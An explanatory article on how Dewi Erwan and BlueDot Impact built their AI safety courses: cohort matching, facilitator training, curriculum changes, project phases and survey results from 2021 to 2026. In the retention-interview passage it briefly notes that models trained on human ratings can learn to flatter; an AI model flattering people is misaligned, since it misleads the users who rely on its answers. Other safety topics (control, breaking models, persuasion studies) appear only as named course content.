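# Dewi Erwan's approach to designing AI safety courses

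## From a Cambridge reading group to a course

Dewi Erwan is a co-founder and the chief executive of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. He comes from Wales, according to *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, his mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme. He was previously Executive Director of Effective Altruism Cambridge, according to the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Its Cambridge branch organised the first two rounds of the course.

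In these courses, AI safety means keeping very capable AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Much of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Technical researchers try to make such systems do what their developers intend, a problem known as alignment, while people in AI governance ask what companies and governments should do. The courses don't cover the everyday ethics of AI. Li-Lian Ang, writing for BlueDot Impact in April 2026, advised anyone who wanted to study biased hiring tools, fairness metrics or corporate compliance to take a different course.

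### A group that suited nobody

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group run by Jamie Bernardi, later Erwan's co-founder at BlueDot. Members read a paper or blog post and met to discuss it. Nobody had made clear whether newcomers needed to know machine learning (ML), and keen newcomers turned up, could not follow, and did not come back. Regular members had large and fairly random gaps in what they knew, while the experienced ones kept explaining the same basic ideas and got little out of it themselves. Bernardi concluded that a group meant for everyone ends up serving no one, and that an organiser should feel free to exclude people as long as they have somewhere else to go.

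Studying alone was not much easier. According to Bernardi, beginners in 2020 were told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, and to talk to researchers. The forum's posts were in no useful order, and beginners could not tell the important ones from the poorly thought-out ones. Talking to researchers meant that the researchers spent hours repeating themselves, and it favoured people bold enough to ask an expert basic questions.

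Erwan compared this situation to a physicist telling people how exciting quantum physics is and urging them to contribute, when no university teaches an undergraduate or postgraduate course in it. Many people had come across the case for AI safety in popular books, on YouTube or through friends, but none had a systematic way to get from there to current research. They spent months or years reading scattered posts and trying to work out who was doing what, and why.

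The comparison with quantum physics is right about the missing course, but it makes AI safety sound a little more settled than it was. Quantum physics has a core that any two lecturers would teach in much the same way. AI safety had no such core in 2020, so whoever wrote its first curriculum (the readings, exercises and discussion activities of a course, in order) would also be deciding what the field was. Bernardi accepts that a curriculum frames the problems as its designer sees them and that full agreement on one is impossible, but argues that publishing one at least gives critics something definite to criticise.

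In November 2020, Erwan discussed the reading group's troubles with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge working on the foundations of alignment, and Ngo offered to put together a structured introduction. As Bernardi remembers it, they meant it as an onboarding course for the reading group. BlueDot later wrote on Impactpool's jobs board page *BlueDot Impact* that the reading groups "evolved into" the courses. The people involved did carry over, but the format was more of a reaction against the reading group, with a fixed order of topics and a fixed set of members instead of open attendance.

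### Two rounds in 2021

Ngo and Erwan first piloted the curriculum with ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world, over seven weeks between January and March 2021. The participants formed two cohorts of five, small groups that stay together for every discussion in a course. Ngo led one and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, led the other. The pilot tested the readings and prepared the ten to lead their own cohorts in later rounds. Ngo then revised the curriculum heavily.

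Applications for the second round opened in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50. He says in one place that 268 arrived and in another that 258 did, without explaining the difference; Bernardi, apparently from memory, says 230. Erwan thought lockdowns might account for part of the demand, since people stuck at home were unusually keen on virtual programmes. Bernardi puts more weight on what he calls an "interest overhang": effective altruists had promoted AI safety as a cause for years without offering the people they persuaded much to do about it.

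Effective Altruism Cambridge accepted 168 participants, a number limited partly by how many facilitators it could find. A facilitator leads a cohort's discussions and knows the subject better than most of its members. Five of the 28 facilitators took two cohorts each, so cohorts averaged about five participants. Most of the people involved lived outside the United Kingdom.

The round began in mid-July with a talk by Ngo introducing machine learning to those with little or no background in it. For the next seven weeks, each cohort met once a week on Zoom for 90 minutes, after about two hours of reading. Some applicants had asked for a governance track, so the organisers wrote a short curriculum that replaced the last three weeks for the governance cohorts. AI safety researchers gave talks and answered questions at five further events. After the discussions, participants could spend about ten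 hours over four weeks on an optional project, then called the capstone.

The course nominally took three and a half hours a week. Participants who answered the final survey reported an average of 4.8 hours, but only 83 of the 168 had filled it in by mid-November, and they may well have been the more enthusiastic ones.

### The case for learning in a group

Anyone could have worked through Ngo's public reading list at home, but Erwan thought most people would not. Looking back on the summer, he put accountability first among the things the programme had provided. Participants tend to read four articles when they have to discuss them on Thursday with the same few people as last week. They often reported this in the survey. One had previously made time for AI safety only occasionally and briefly, and was now trying to set aside several hours a week for it.

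The facilitator could guide people by adding what the readings left out, steering the conversation and helping with confusions as they arose. Erwan also valued the friendships people formed, which he thought mattered more here than in an ordinary subject. Effective altruists deliberately look for problems that few others work on, so in most parts of the world a person who takes one up will have no colleagues or fellow students nearby. People who get to know each other on a course can later share job openings and informal know-how, or start a project together.

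His remaining reason was that learning with other people makes the subject more believable. The idea that AI might cause a catastrophe sounds like science fiction to many people when they first hear it. It sounds less so after seven weeks with people they have come to like who take it seriously and are acting on it.

Likeable people can also make a weak argument persuasive. Of those who answered the survey, 42% had become more concerned about AI risk during the course and 5% less concerned. Good arguments or friendly pressure could explain this result. Erwan seems to have been aware of this problem. He wanted participants to develop their own views on which global problems matter most rather than defer to a consensus among effective altruists. He also wondered whether a separate programme should weigh the arguments for and against the importance of AI safety, since this one mainly introduced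 the arguments in favour.

The evidence on accountability is better, though weaker than it first looks. About 120 of the 168 participants, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of their discussions. Bernardi says that between 75% and 80% of people completed the courses over the years, against roughly 20% for large open online courses. Some of the gap must come from selection, because these participants had applied and been chosen, whereas anyone can enrol in an open online course on a whim. Erwan also admitted that a few cohorts dwindled to nothing while others thrived, and blamed poor matching of members, uneven facilitation and difficulty rescheduling across time zones.

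### Two early objections

Some people in the field did not want a course. Bernardi recalls that they had taught themselves from the original papers and posts, when there was no other way in, and suspected that any serious person could do the same. Bernardi partly agrees, because someone willing to reason through the whole problem from first principles would plausibly make a good researcher, and in the early days a large number of graduates would have had few places to go next.

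Bernardi replies that even the ablest people lose a lot of time building their own syllabus and may still miss the most important work. A field also eventually needs more people than just its most determined self-starters. Outsiders can also find gaps more easily when the existing ideas are laid out in one place. A participant from the summer of 2021 gave some support to the point about time, guessing that they would have read most of the material eventually and that the course had brought the best of it forward by months or years. That is a real benefit, but a smaller one than turning someone into a researcher who would never otherwise have become one.

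The second, more worrying objection was that a course on the dangers of AGI tells participants that AGI may be possible, and some of them might decide to build it. Bernardi considers this caution reasonable for the time before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people outside the field had thought much about AGI. He answers that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety and were not simply curious about what AGI could do. He adds that once ChatGPT had put AGI in the news every week, a course could add very little to the attention it received.

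Neither answer does much to justify the decision as it stood in 2021. ChatGPT was still more than a year away, and what applicants say about their motives is weak evidence because they know what the organisers hope to hear. Erwan gave this same reason for measuring interest in safety careers with a survey at the end instead of the application form. Bernardi does not claim to have satisfied the critics. The organisers went ahead because they judged that making the field easier to enter was worth some risk of speeding up the dangerous side of the technology.

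### From 2022 to 2026

A third round followed in early 2022. Later that year the people who had been running the AI course and a sister course on alternative proteins set up an organisation of their own, so that they could, as BlueDot Impact put it in the announcement, focus solely on the courses. They had already spent some months working with teaching specialists to make the discussions more engaging, and collecting opportunities for participants to take up afterwards. The AI courses went by the name AGI Safety Fundamentals, later AI Safety Fundamentals. (BlueDot Impact has no connection with BlueDot, a Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases. The shared name annoyed at least one biosecurity specialist, who had both organisations in the same professional network.)

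The table combines Erwan's figures for 2021 with the later history in BlueDot Impact's *About us*.

| Year | What changed | People on the courses |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Pilot and summer round, under Effective Altruism Cambridge | 10, then 168 |
| 2022 | BlueDot Impact founded | 400 |
| 2023 | Expansion to AI governance and biosecurity; move to London | 900 |
| 2024 | $5 million raised | 3,500 |
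| 2025 | Monthly courses; $25 million raised | no figure given |
| 2026 | Headquarters moved to San Francisco | over 10,000 in total by late November |

BlueDot does not say whether the numbers for 2023 and 2024 are annual figures or running totals, so they are a poor basis for calculating a growth rate. It also now does more than run courses. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* lists courses, in-person programmes and grants, all meant to get people working full-time on the problems.

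BlueDot Impact now offers most of its courses in two versions, an intensive one that takes about five hours a day for five days and a part-time one that takes about five hours a week for about five weeks. In both, each unit consists of two to three hours of reading followed by a two-hour discussion among about eight people. AGI Strategy, the course that BlueDot recommends taking first, involves 25 hours of planned work. The summer 2021 round involved nearly the same amount, with seven weeks of three and a half hours, or 24.5 hours before the project. Participants still spend about ten hours in discussion, but the groups are larger and the course runs over a shorter period.

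The five-day version suits people who can take a week off but could not keep an evening free for two months. But because the cohort meets every day, they can't follow the advice of 2021 participants to do the readings a few days before each session, which leaves time for the ideas to settle and for questions to come up.

Some people have taken the material back to a local group. According to AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, ten to twelve people were due to meet in Montréal on Monday evenings from 23 November 2026 to work through BlueDot's curriculum in three-hour discussions. Erwan guessed in 2021 that in-person groups would probably convey the ideas more faithfully than online ones and do more for a local community. He kept the course mainly online because most cities did not have enough interested applicants or good facilitators for an in-person group.

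## How cohorts are formed and facilitators trained

Erwan later blamed the dwindling of cohorts in summer 2021 partly on how participants had been grouped. BlueDot has since automated most of the matching, but the aim has barely changed. Each cohort should have participants with similar backgrounds who are free at the same time, and a facilitator who knows more than they do.

### Matching people in 2021

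The organisers ranked participants and facilitators together, combining estimates of their AI safety knowledge, machine learning skill and career stage. They then divided the ranking into blocks of 15 neighbouring participants and added three facilitators of similar rank to each block. Everyone in a block marked their free hours on a shared page of LettuceMeet, an online scheduling tool. Thomas Woodside's algorithm used the answers to look for three weekly times, each of which suited a different set of five participants and a facilitator. Each set became a cohort.

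Blocks of 15 were a compromise between picking each cohort in advance and polling all 168 participants at once. Erwan thought the members of a preselected cohort would probably fail to find a shared time across so many time zones, and he expected a single poll to be a mess. A block of 15 left some slack for scheduling and still kept people from opposite ends of the ranking out of the same cohort.

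Erwan wanted the members of a cohort to have as much shared context as possible. The Cambridge reading group had shown the problems that arise when they have little, and in a group of five, one person who is far ahead or far behind can change the whole conversation. Facilitators generally agreed that it was important to match people by expertise. In the final survey, about 83% of respondents felt comfortable contributing to discussions, 11% said they "kind of" could and 2% felt they couldn't. Some of those who held back felt less knowledgeable or more junior than the rest of their cohort, a problem the ranking should have prevented. Others had no strong opinion on the week's topic or struggled with the language.

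Vague questions on the application forms made the ranking less reliable. When asked what they would like to learn about AI safety, for example, some people wrote at length while others wrote one sentence. For the next round, Erwan asked much more directly about experience.

The scheduling also had more mundane problems. LettuceMeet showed people in India one hour of each day instead of 24, so Erwan sent them a different tool and copied their answers across by hand. For people in California, the column headed Sunday ran from 4 pm on Sunday to 4 pm on Monday, with nothing to mark where the day changed. The page also displayed the dates of the first week, and many people thought they only had to give their availability for that week. As a result, a time that suited everyone in week one could be impossible in week two.

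### Keeping cohorts going

Even people who fill in the form correctly sometimes travel, fall ill or change jobs. In 2021, a participant who couldn't make a session had to miss it, message Erwan, or ask the whole cohort to reschedule. Finding other cohorts for these people was among the organisers' biggest administrative jobs during the round. Erwan thought he should have stepped in sooner when someone missed more than one session. He planned to move people out of badly matched or shrinking cohorts, to email absentees automatically with other sessions later in the week, and to have backup facilitators ready.

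Erwan wrote for BlueDot Impact in 2024 that the team had not known who attended each session in 2022, because facilitators mostly ignored the form for reporting attendance. By 2024, participants joined through a login that recorded their attendance, and staff broke up cohorts that had become too small. Software also created the cohorts and let people switch between them. The logistics of the 2022 course had taken one person three months of full-time work, but by 2024 they took about a fifth of a full-time job.

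Adam Jones, who worked on the courses at BlueDot, reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) that 93% of confirmed participants attended their first meeting, an icebreaker. BlueDot then received 1,052 requests to change cohort, and staff had to process 15% of them, or nearly 160, manually. The software had usually found no suitable cohort in these cases, so staff chose between overfilling a cohort and placing someone with people at a very different level. Some requests came from bugs in the software. The number of requests fell once BlueDot explained the difficulty to participants and made them give a reason.

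Jones normally capped cohorts at eight or nine people, but let them grow if many participants were asking to move. He ran the course week from Sunday to Saturday so that someone away for a weekend could attend on the weekend before or after. A bigger course made this easier, because participants who missed a session had more alternatives and staff could be stricter about cohort size. The five-day courses that BlueDot now offers cover a new unit every day, so someone who misses a discussion has only a few hours to find another.

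Some of the remedies caused new problems. In March 2024 BlueDot began automatically removing anyone who missed two sessions in a row, but a bug sent removal emails to people who should have stayed. Jones saw no clear fall in absences, though he thought a working version would help. On the June 2024 course, BlueDot found that some participants and facilitators were frustrated when staff disbanded their small cohorts. In one case staff gave little warning and no option to continue, which BlueDot called a likely mistake.

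BlueDot and its founders have published several attendance figures, which measure different things.

| Courses | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | Participants who attended at least 75% of discussions | 71% |
| March 2024 | Participants who attended the final discussion before the projects | 71% |
| June 2024 | Participants who attended the final discussion before the projects | 67% |
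| BlueDot's courses over the years, according to Bernardi | Participants who completed the course | 75–80% |
| Large open online courses, according to Bernardi | People who enrolled and completed the course | about 20% |

The two figures of 71% don't show that attendance held steady from 2021 to 2024, because someone could attend the last discussion after missing half the others, or attend nearly all of them and miss the last. Bernardi's completion rates are less comparable still, even before allowing for selection.

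The two 2024 figures measure the same thing. BlueDot Impact suggested that attendance fell in June because the course was a week longer, and the arithmetic supports this. If people had dropped out at the same weekly rate in both rounds, the extra week would have lowered attendance from 71% to about 68%.

### Finding and training facilitators

Good facilitators were hard to find. The 28 who led cohorts in summer 2021 ranged from computer science undergraduates to a machine-learning professional, and some had never led a discussion before. The 15 who answered a survey at the end had read, on average, 68% of the core readings before the programme began, so many were learning part of the material only slightly ahead of their cohorts. They spent an average of 2.6 hours a week on the work outside sessions.

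Facilitators were trained in an optional one-hour workshop, where they discussed good practice and took turns playing a facilitator in a difficult discussion. They also had a written guide with general tips and suggested questions for each week. For the following round, in early 2022, Erwan offered facilitators £800, which they could keep, donate or decline, so that nobody with the right knowledge would have to turn the work down for lack of money.

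The money did not end the shortage of facilitators. Erwan said that in 2022 the team was still sending last-minute messages to people in its network to ask whether they or anyone they knew could facilitate. He described this as a significant barrier to growth.

BlueDot then put more effort into training facilitators. Erwan and his team invited two Australian academics, Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel, to design a course, which they taught in January and February 2023. It had two 90-minute online sessions a week apart, with an hour or two of preparation. Saeri and Noetel explain in *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills* that BlueDot's facilitators already knew the subject and needed help leading a group.

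Saeri and Noetel soon adapted the course for effective altruism organisers in Australia and New Zealand. In their account of that version, participants practised leading a discussion and got immediate feedback from the others. They also learned a cycle called APPLES: ask a question, pause, pick someone to answer, listen, elaborate on the answer and summarise. Participants' confidence rose by about half a point on a five-point scale, but only seven people completed the final survey. Saeri and Noetel doubted that the training would scale easily. Some participants had most valued an atmosphere in which they felt safe to fail, and that depends heavily on who runs the session.

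BlueDot made training a standard part of the facilitator's job. Under terms later published by AI Safety Fundamentals, new facilitators trained for two weeks, with two hours of study and a two-hour discussion each week. They had to know the curriculum and have worked in a relevant field, such as machine-learning research or public policy. BlueDot paid them £80 for each training or discussion unit and £60 for each of the lighter icebreaker and project meetings. A facilitator earned £1,180 in total for one cohort and £940 for each additional cohort.

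In 2024 BlueDot Impact also created the role of Teaching Fellow, a facilitator employed half-time to full-time to lead five to ten cohorts at once. Other facilitators usually led one or two. Erwan says candidates had to lead a mock discussion before BlueDot selected them. Teaching Fellows also helped revise the curriculum and offered participants individual calls. BlueDot wanted more of them because it expected to train about 3,000 people that year, which would take roughly 400 cohorts.

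Quality was another reason to have people lead several cohorts. BlueDot Impact said in its 2024 job advert, *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, that those who did so tended to run better sessions, help participants more after the course and give more useful feedback on the curriculum. Practice may well explain this, since someone who leads the same discussion seven times in a week will soon learn which questions fail to get people talking. But the people who took on several cohorts may also have been the keenest and most capable to begin with.

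Teaching Fellows received the standard rates, or £4,900 to £9,600 for a 16-week round. BlueDot estimated that facilitators earned £27 to £40 an hour at these rates, but it also told applicants to expect 15 to 30 hours of work a week, which works out to about £20 an hour over the full 16 weeks.

By 2026 BlueDot was paying facilitators more and expecting more of them. BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator*, an advert from that year, offered $250 a session, based on three hours of preparation and two of discussion, and $150 for each additional group. A facilitator with one AGI Strategy cohort would earn $1,250 over five sessions. Applicants needed direct experience in the field and knowledge well beyond the curriculum. BlueDot did not want people who preferred lecturing or who saw the work as easy extra income. It also wanted facilitators to spot exceptional participants and help them find opportunities,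 and it paid separately for individual mentoring.

BlueDot also kept its training course for facilitators, which BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator Training* describes as a mixture of theory and practical skills for leading discussions. It still uses the title Teaching Fellow. According to BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, a Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance leads each cohort on that course.

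### What happens in a session

Participants in 2021 rated their facilitators 8.41 out of 10 on average and the discussions 7.80. Ratings of the discussions varied more, as one would expect when some cohorts thrived and others fell apart. Only about half the participants answered, so the true averages may have been lower.

The discussions in those days depended heavily on the facilitator. One facilitator who was pleased with their sessions gave participants about ten minutes at the start to read the suggested questions and write their own, then had them vote on which to discuss. Another asked a different member each week to summarise the readings and chair the discussion. Facilitators advised their successors to leave time for socialising, ask what people wanted from the session and steer tangents back to the topic.

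Some participants could have talked for hours, while others were tired or had run out of things to say after an hour. Erwan kept 90 minutes as the default session length but told facilitators to adapt it to their cohort and to take a break halfway through. He also suggested they talk to each participant individually in or before the first week, so they would know who had relevant expertise and when to draw on it.

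By 2024 BlueDot Impact was planning sessions in much more detail. It gave facilitators adaptable step-by-step guides and listed role-plays, case studies and debates among the activities. In one activity, called teach-swap-explain, participants each research a different case before the session and then teach it to one another. In another, pairs who disagree about a statement debate it in a breakout room, a separate video call for part of the group.

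Participants liked this approach. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) thought that the popularity of the curriculum, including these activities, had improved attendance. This is hard to establish because, as he notes, BlueDot had no attendance data from an earlier alignment course for comparison.

The most detailed evidence comes from BlueDot Impact's interviews with participants on the June 2024 course. Most named teach-swap-explain and the paired arguments as their favourite activities. Teaching a case made them prepare properly, and arguing in pairs gave them time to work out what they thought. One person disliked teach-swap-explain because other members sometimes prepared badly or chose the same case. Breakouts worked less well for very technical material, when neither person in a pair knew the answer.

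The interviewees said good facilitators let a lively discussion run over a little, cut a dull one short, gave people time to think, and put questions to anyone who had been silent for a while. They also pushed people to be critical. When a participant repeated what AI companies were saying, for example, a facilitator might ask whether it was true. Knowing the subject mattered too, because most participants had used AI models to explain difficult papers and sometimes learned only in the session that the explanation was wrong.

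People also said they were more willing to risk a wrong answer when the setting felt comfortable and little was at stake. This is in tension with the 2026 facilitator's job of scouting for talent, because participants who know the facilitator might recommend them for a job have a reason to hide their confusion.

The interviewers tested what people had retained by asking them to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. About eight weeks after studying it, most could describe the general idea and some of its problems, such as models learning to flatter. Few could explain how developers use the ratings to train a second model that predicts people's preferences, and then train the first model to score well with it. That seems a respectable result for an introductory course, but the people interviewed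 had all stayed to the end of the discussions. BlueDot also invited several who had dropped out, but none replied.

### Local groups and reshuffled cohorts

In 2021, Erwan left open the question of how far to organise cohorts locally. He saw advantages in meeting in person, but even in a city with enough applicants, the members of a local cohort would probably differ more in knowledge and technical skill than those of an online one.

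BlueDot still gives priority to matching participants with groups. According to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, applicants give their availability and BlueDot tries to place them in one of the many groups it runs across time zones. It also allows official local cohorts. Their facilitators must have led a BlueDot cohort before or know the field deeply, and BlueDot pays them the usual rate. Participants must get through the normal application process, and if too few do, the cohort does not go ahead. Anyone else can run an independent version with BlueDot's curriculum and facilitator training materials, but BlueDot won't train the facilitators itself. That is a limitation, given what Saeri and Noetel learned about the importance of a good trainer.

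The other question was whether to move everyone into new cohorts halfway through a course. This could double the number of people each participant got to know, which appealed to Erwan because participants valued these connections highly. But participants would have to get comfortable with a new group, and scheduling could be very difficult. He also wondered whether people get most of the benefit of knowing each other in the first few sessions, which would favour swapping, or whether later sessions are worth as much or more, which would favour keeping cohorts together. He leaned quite heavily towards keeping them together.

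BlueDot tried reshuffling cohorts in March 2024, when participants moved from the discussions to their projects. Jones called it a mistake. It confused participants and facilitators and created extra work, and some people said they would rather have stayed in their original cohorts. The many individual switches between cohorts also suggest that moving people has drawbacks. Some of the June interviewees enjoyed their new cohorts, but others felt less connected to the people in them and were more hesitant to answer questions.

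In June 2024, BlueDot Impact kept cohorts together for the project phase, and attendance in that phase improved. BlueDot thought this might have helped, but it had also introduced project templates, weekly goals and more feedback between participants, so the improvement can't be credited to stable cohorts alone.

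## Readings, exercises and projects

Even a well-matched cohort with a good facilitator needs something worth discussing. There was no textbook in 2021, so someone had to choose each week's readings, put them in an order a newcomer could follow, and explain how each led to the next.

### What participants made of the first reading list

One participant from summer 2021 guessed that without the reading list they would have spent another year or two reading technical papers now and then, with a worse sense of which ones mattered. Another said they would have felt obliged to follow every link in every post, in case somebody had already refuted their idea. The course gave them the confidence to start writing. A good list also shows people what they can safely skip. But beginners have to trust whoever chose the readings, because they can't yet judge what is missing.

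Participants rated the readings 7.48 out of 10 on average, slightly lower than the discussions. A few found them abstract or "philosophical" and wanted more about problems in current machine learning. One thought some of the governance material mostly repeated intuitions and open questions.

Many people also finished the course confused about some of its central ideas, often outer alignment, inner alignment and mesa-optimisers. Outer alignment means giving an AI system a training objective that captures what its developers want. Inner alignment means the trained system pursues that objective rather than some other goal that happened to score well in training. A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from its training objective.

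People also struggled with two proposals for supervising AI on work too hard for a person to check. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants. Developers train a new assistant to imitate the combined result, then repeat the process with the better assistant. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that judging the argument is easier than finding the answer.

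Some of this confusion probably came from the subject rather than the readings. One participant started out thinking that "mesa-optimisers" was just a fancy name for distribution shift, where a system encounters data unlike its training data. By the end they were still confused but thought there was more to the idea, which seems like progress.

The exercises did much worse, with an average rating of 5.74, the lowest that participants gave any part of the programme. Most were long questions to think about during or after the readings. Facilitators didn't ask about them in the discussions, so participants felt none of the pressure that got them through the readings. A minority found the exercises very helpful, so the questions themselves may have been fine.

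### From a reading list to planned sessions

In a 2024 post for BlueDot Impact, Erwan described how the courses had changed since 2022. The 2022 curriculum, which Ngo had designed, was a static list of resources, and the discussion plans were a few open-ended prompts. By 2024 the readings formed a connected narrative, participants did harder exercises before each session, and session activities served stated learning objectives. The team had not known in 2022 whether people were reading the material. By 2024 participants ticked off each reading online and commented on it, and staff revised the curriculum while the course was running.

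A learning objective describes what someone should be able to do by the end of a session. One from 2024 was to outline how developers train a neural network with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. With an objective this specific, a course designer can ask whether each reading or activity helps participants meet it. Bernardi recommends also telling participants how each resource serves the objective.

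BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, the introduction to a 2026 unit, is an example of a connected narrative. It begins with the strategies that participants compared in the previous unit, then turns to what would happen to those strategies if AI greatly sped up research. One reading sets out the scenario, another gives competing models of automated research, and a third is OpenAI's account of its own work. Participants have to look for the points where people or computing power would still slow research down. Someone given only the links might well read the three as separate articles on the same theme.

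Erwan gave no figures for how much better the new sessions were, but Adam Jones found that 91% of the core resources in the March 2024 round had average ratings above 4 out of 5. The average across 6,118 ratings was 4.35. Videos were rated slightly higher than text. The lowest scores, both 3.7, went to an article about the chip maker Nvidia, which Jones removed, and an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. The averages for the later weeks are slightly inflated because people who had lost interest had already left.

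About as many very low ratings came from people who found a resource too easy as from people who found it too hard. Jones took this as a sign that the level was about right and that he didn't need to split the course by technical skill. His interpretation seems more likely than the alternative, that the course was wrong for both groups, because very few ratings were this low. Optional resources rarely had more than 20 readers, so he decided to concentrate on the core ones.

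The exercises that prepared participants for teach-swap-explain largely solved the problem of 2021, because anyone who skipped them had nothing to teach. Participants enjoyed newer activities, such as trying to break real AI models and role-playing the arrival of AGI. Votes on controversial statements didn't work well when everyone agreed, so Jones looked for more divisive statements. He noticed that asking how to improve a proposal led to better discussions than asking why it might fail or whether it was good.

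*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot Impact also added self-marked comprehension questions, optional technical exercises, and a session on robustness, unlearning and control for that round. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and control means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. The session on mechanistic interpretability had the highest ratings but also drew the most complaints, since several people found it very difficult. The weakest session was the one meant to explain what alignment is, and BlueDot Impact admitted that the session's learning objectives weren't very clear.

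In March, 16% of responses to the final survey mentioned technical problems with the course website, which sometimes deleted people's answers to exercises. The problem continued in June, and BlueDot then thought it had fixed it.

BlueDot also began to write more of its own material. Jones says the team wrote an introduction to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check, because they could find no good alternative. Participants particularly liked it. By June BlueDot was writing much more, to make sure the explanations were accurate. Experts in a young field mostly write for each other, so the perfect introductory article often doesn't exist. But an organiser who writes the readings as well as choosing them has even more influence over how beginners see the field.

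### The project phase

Participants gave the ten-hour capstone of 2021 an average of 6.55 out of 10, but opinions varied more than on any other part of the programme. Most of the low ratings came from people who hadn't finished a project. Those who had finished often said the main benefit was having a reason to sit down and do it. One person wrote a paper on using AI to help with AI safety, was proud of it, and planned to show it to researchers.

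Erwan blamed himself for some of the problems. He didn't properly announce the project details until about the sixth of the seven weeks, because the organisers weren't sure how to structure the projects. A talk on planning research that leads to something useful came near the end of the project phase, too late for most people to use the advice. Participants asked for more time, more help from experts and facilitators, and project partners. One said a 15-minute chat about their idea would have helped immensely.

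For the next round, Erwan planned to explain the project from the beginning, allow teams and longer projects, and add more check-ins and a showcase. He also hoped that established organisations would mentor a few participants. He was unsure whether to make the project compulsory, since this would give everyone a push but waste the time of people who had little to gain.

Getting participants to start projects was still difficult in March 2024. According to Jones, 74% of participants attended the last discussion (he later put it at 71%), but only 54% attended the first project session, and 36% submitted a project. Facilitators thought many of the suggested ideas were too ambitious for beginners.

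In June, half the participants submitted a project, compared with 17% in early 2023. By then BlueDot was also giving them examples of good projects, along with the new templates and weekly goals. Judges rated 56% of the submissions as high quality, up from 42% in March. The increase in quality is less certain than the rise in submissions, because BlueDot formally recruited judges for the first time in June, and they may have had different standards. Participants had 20 hours, twice as long as in 2021, but some still said it was too short.

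### Does feedback on proposals help?

Participants in 2021 had wanted early feedback on their ideas. Jones tested whether this works and published the result in October 2024, according to BlueDot Impact's *Blog*. BlueDot Impact explained that staff had time to comment on only about half the proposals for the June course, so they randomly chose 41 to receive feedback and 40 to go without. Staff feedback consisted of comments in the planning document and general advice on narrowing the project or making it more original or useful. All participants still got feedback from their cohort and facilitator.

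Judges then scored the finished projects from 1 to 5 on communication, relevance and research quality, with research quality counting double in the total.

| Result | With staff feedback | Without staff feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that led to a submitted project | 78% | 85% |
| Submitted projects judged high quality | 49% | 60% |
| Communication | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Relevance | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Research quality | 2.9 | 3.2 |
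| Total, out of 20 | 12.5 | 12.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Jones suggested that participants may already have been getting enough feedback, or that the success of beginners' projects depends mostly on skill and available time, which comments on an idea can't change. He also suggested that criticism at the start may have discouraged some people. He had not tested any of these explanations.

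The random choice makes this better evidence than most of what BlueDot has published about its courses, but the test was small. A rough calculation from the submission rates gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 24 percentage points to a rise of about 10, so a modest benefit is still possible. The result also applies only to written comments from staff on top of other feedback, so it doesn't show that mentoring is useless.

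About four in five people who sent in a proposal by late August submitted a project, compared with half of all participants. So most of those who never submitted a project had not sent a proposal by then, and better comments on proposals could not have helped them.

### A separate course for projects

In a BlueDot Impact proposal from September 2024, Jones suggested removing the project phase from the main courses. The alignment and governance courses each lasted 13 weeks and shared almost two-thirds of their content. A separate project course would attract people who really wanted to do a project, and they could do more than one. The change would also remove an obstacle for people already working in AI safety who had skipped the main course because they didn't need a project. The risk was that fewer people would make anything after the discussions. Jones called the expected benefits highly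 speculative.

BlueDot Impact now runs a project course. *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* describes 25 hours of work with a weekly one-hour check-in among about eight participants and an expert, but BlueDot Impact gave the length as 30 hours in July 2026. Applicants need to be comfortable with coding, and graduates of the technical course have priority. Those who can't code may write something instead, such as a reflection on an earlier course.

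The mentors do much more than the staff who commented on proposals in 2024. According to BlueDot Impact's *Mentor*, a job advert, they spend about four hours a week supporting individuals, on top of the check-in, and are paid $250 a session for four sessions. They help people decide what is worth working on and are supposed to make sure everyone publishes. Participants can also apply for small grants to pay for computing. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Demo Day* invites the public to hear short talks on the best projects, much like the showcase Erwan wanted in 2021.

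Participants usually extend or repeat existing research, which is a sensible aim for 25 hours. Some have reproduced findings from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, or fixed problems in TransformerLens, a software library for studying the inside of language models. One published example, *Reproducing FAR.AI's Study on LLMs' Persuasion Attempts at Harmful Topics*, listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), repeats a safety research group's study of whether language models will try to persuade people of harmful things.

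### The 2025 range of courses

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering and whose results surprised even experts. BlueDot concluded that its courses weren't comprehensive enough for what was coming. Its staff then interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, how quickly it would spread, and what governments would need to see before they acted.

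BlueDot Impact reported in 2025 that the experts disagreed about strategy. Those most worried about malicious users tended to want governments to control who could train and use powerful AI. Those most worried about a few people gaining too much power preferred to let many groups develop it while making society more resilient. BlueDot built its new range of courses around defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several independent safeguards in case one fails. A nuclear reactor, for example, has backup cooling and a containment vessel.

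BlueDot described five layers of defence for AI:

- Prevent reckless or hostile groups from training dangerous models.
- Detect dangerous abilities before they cause harm.
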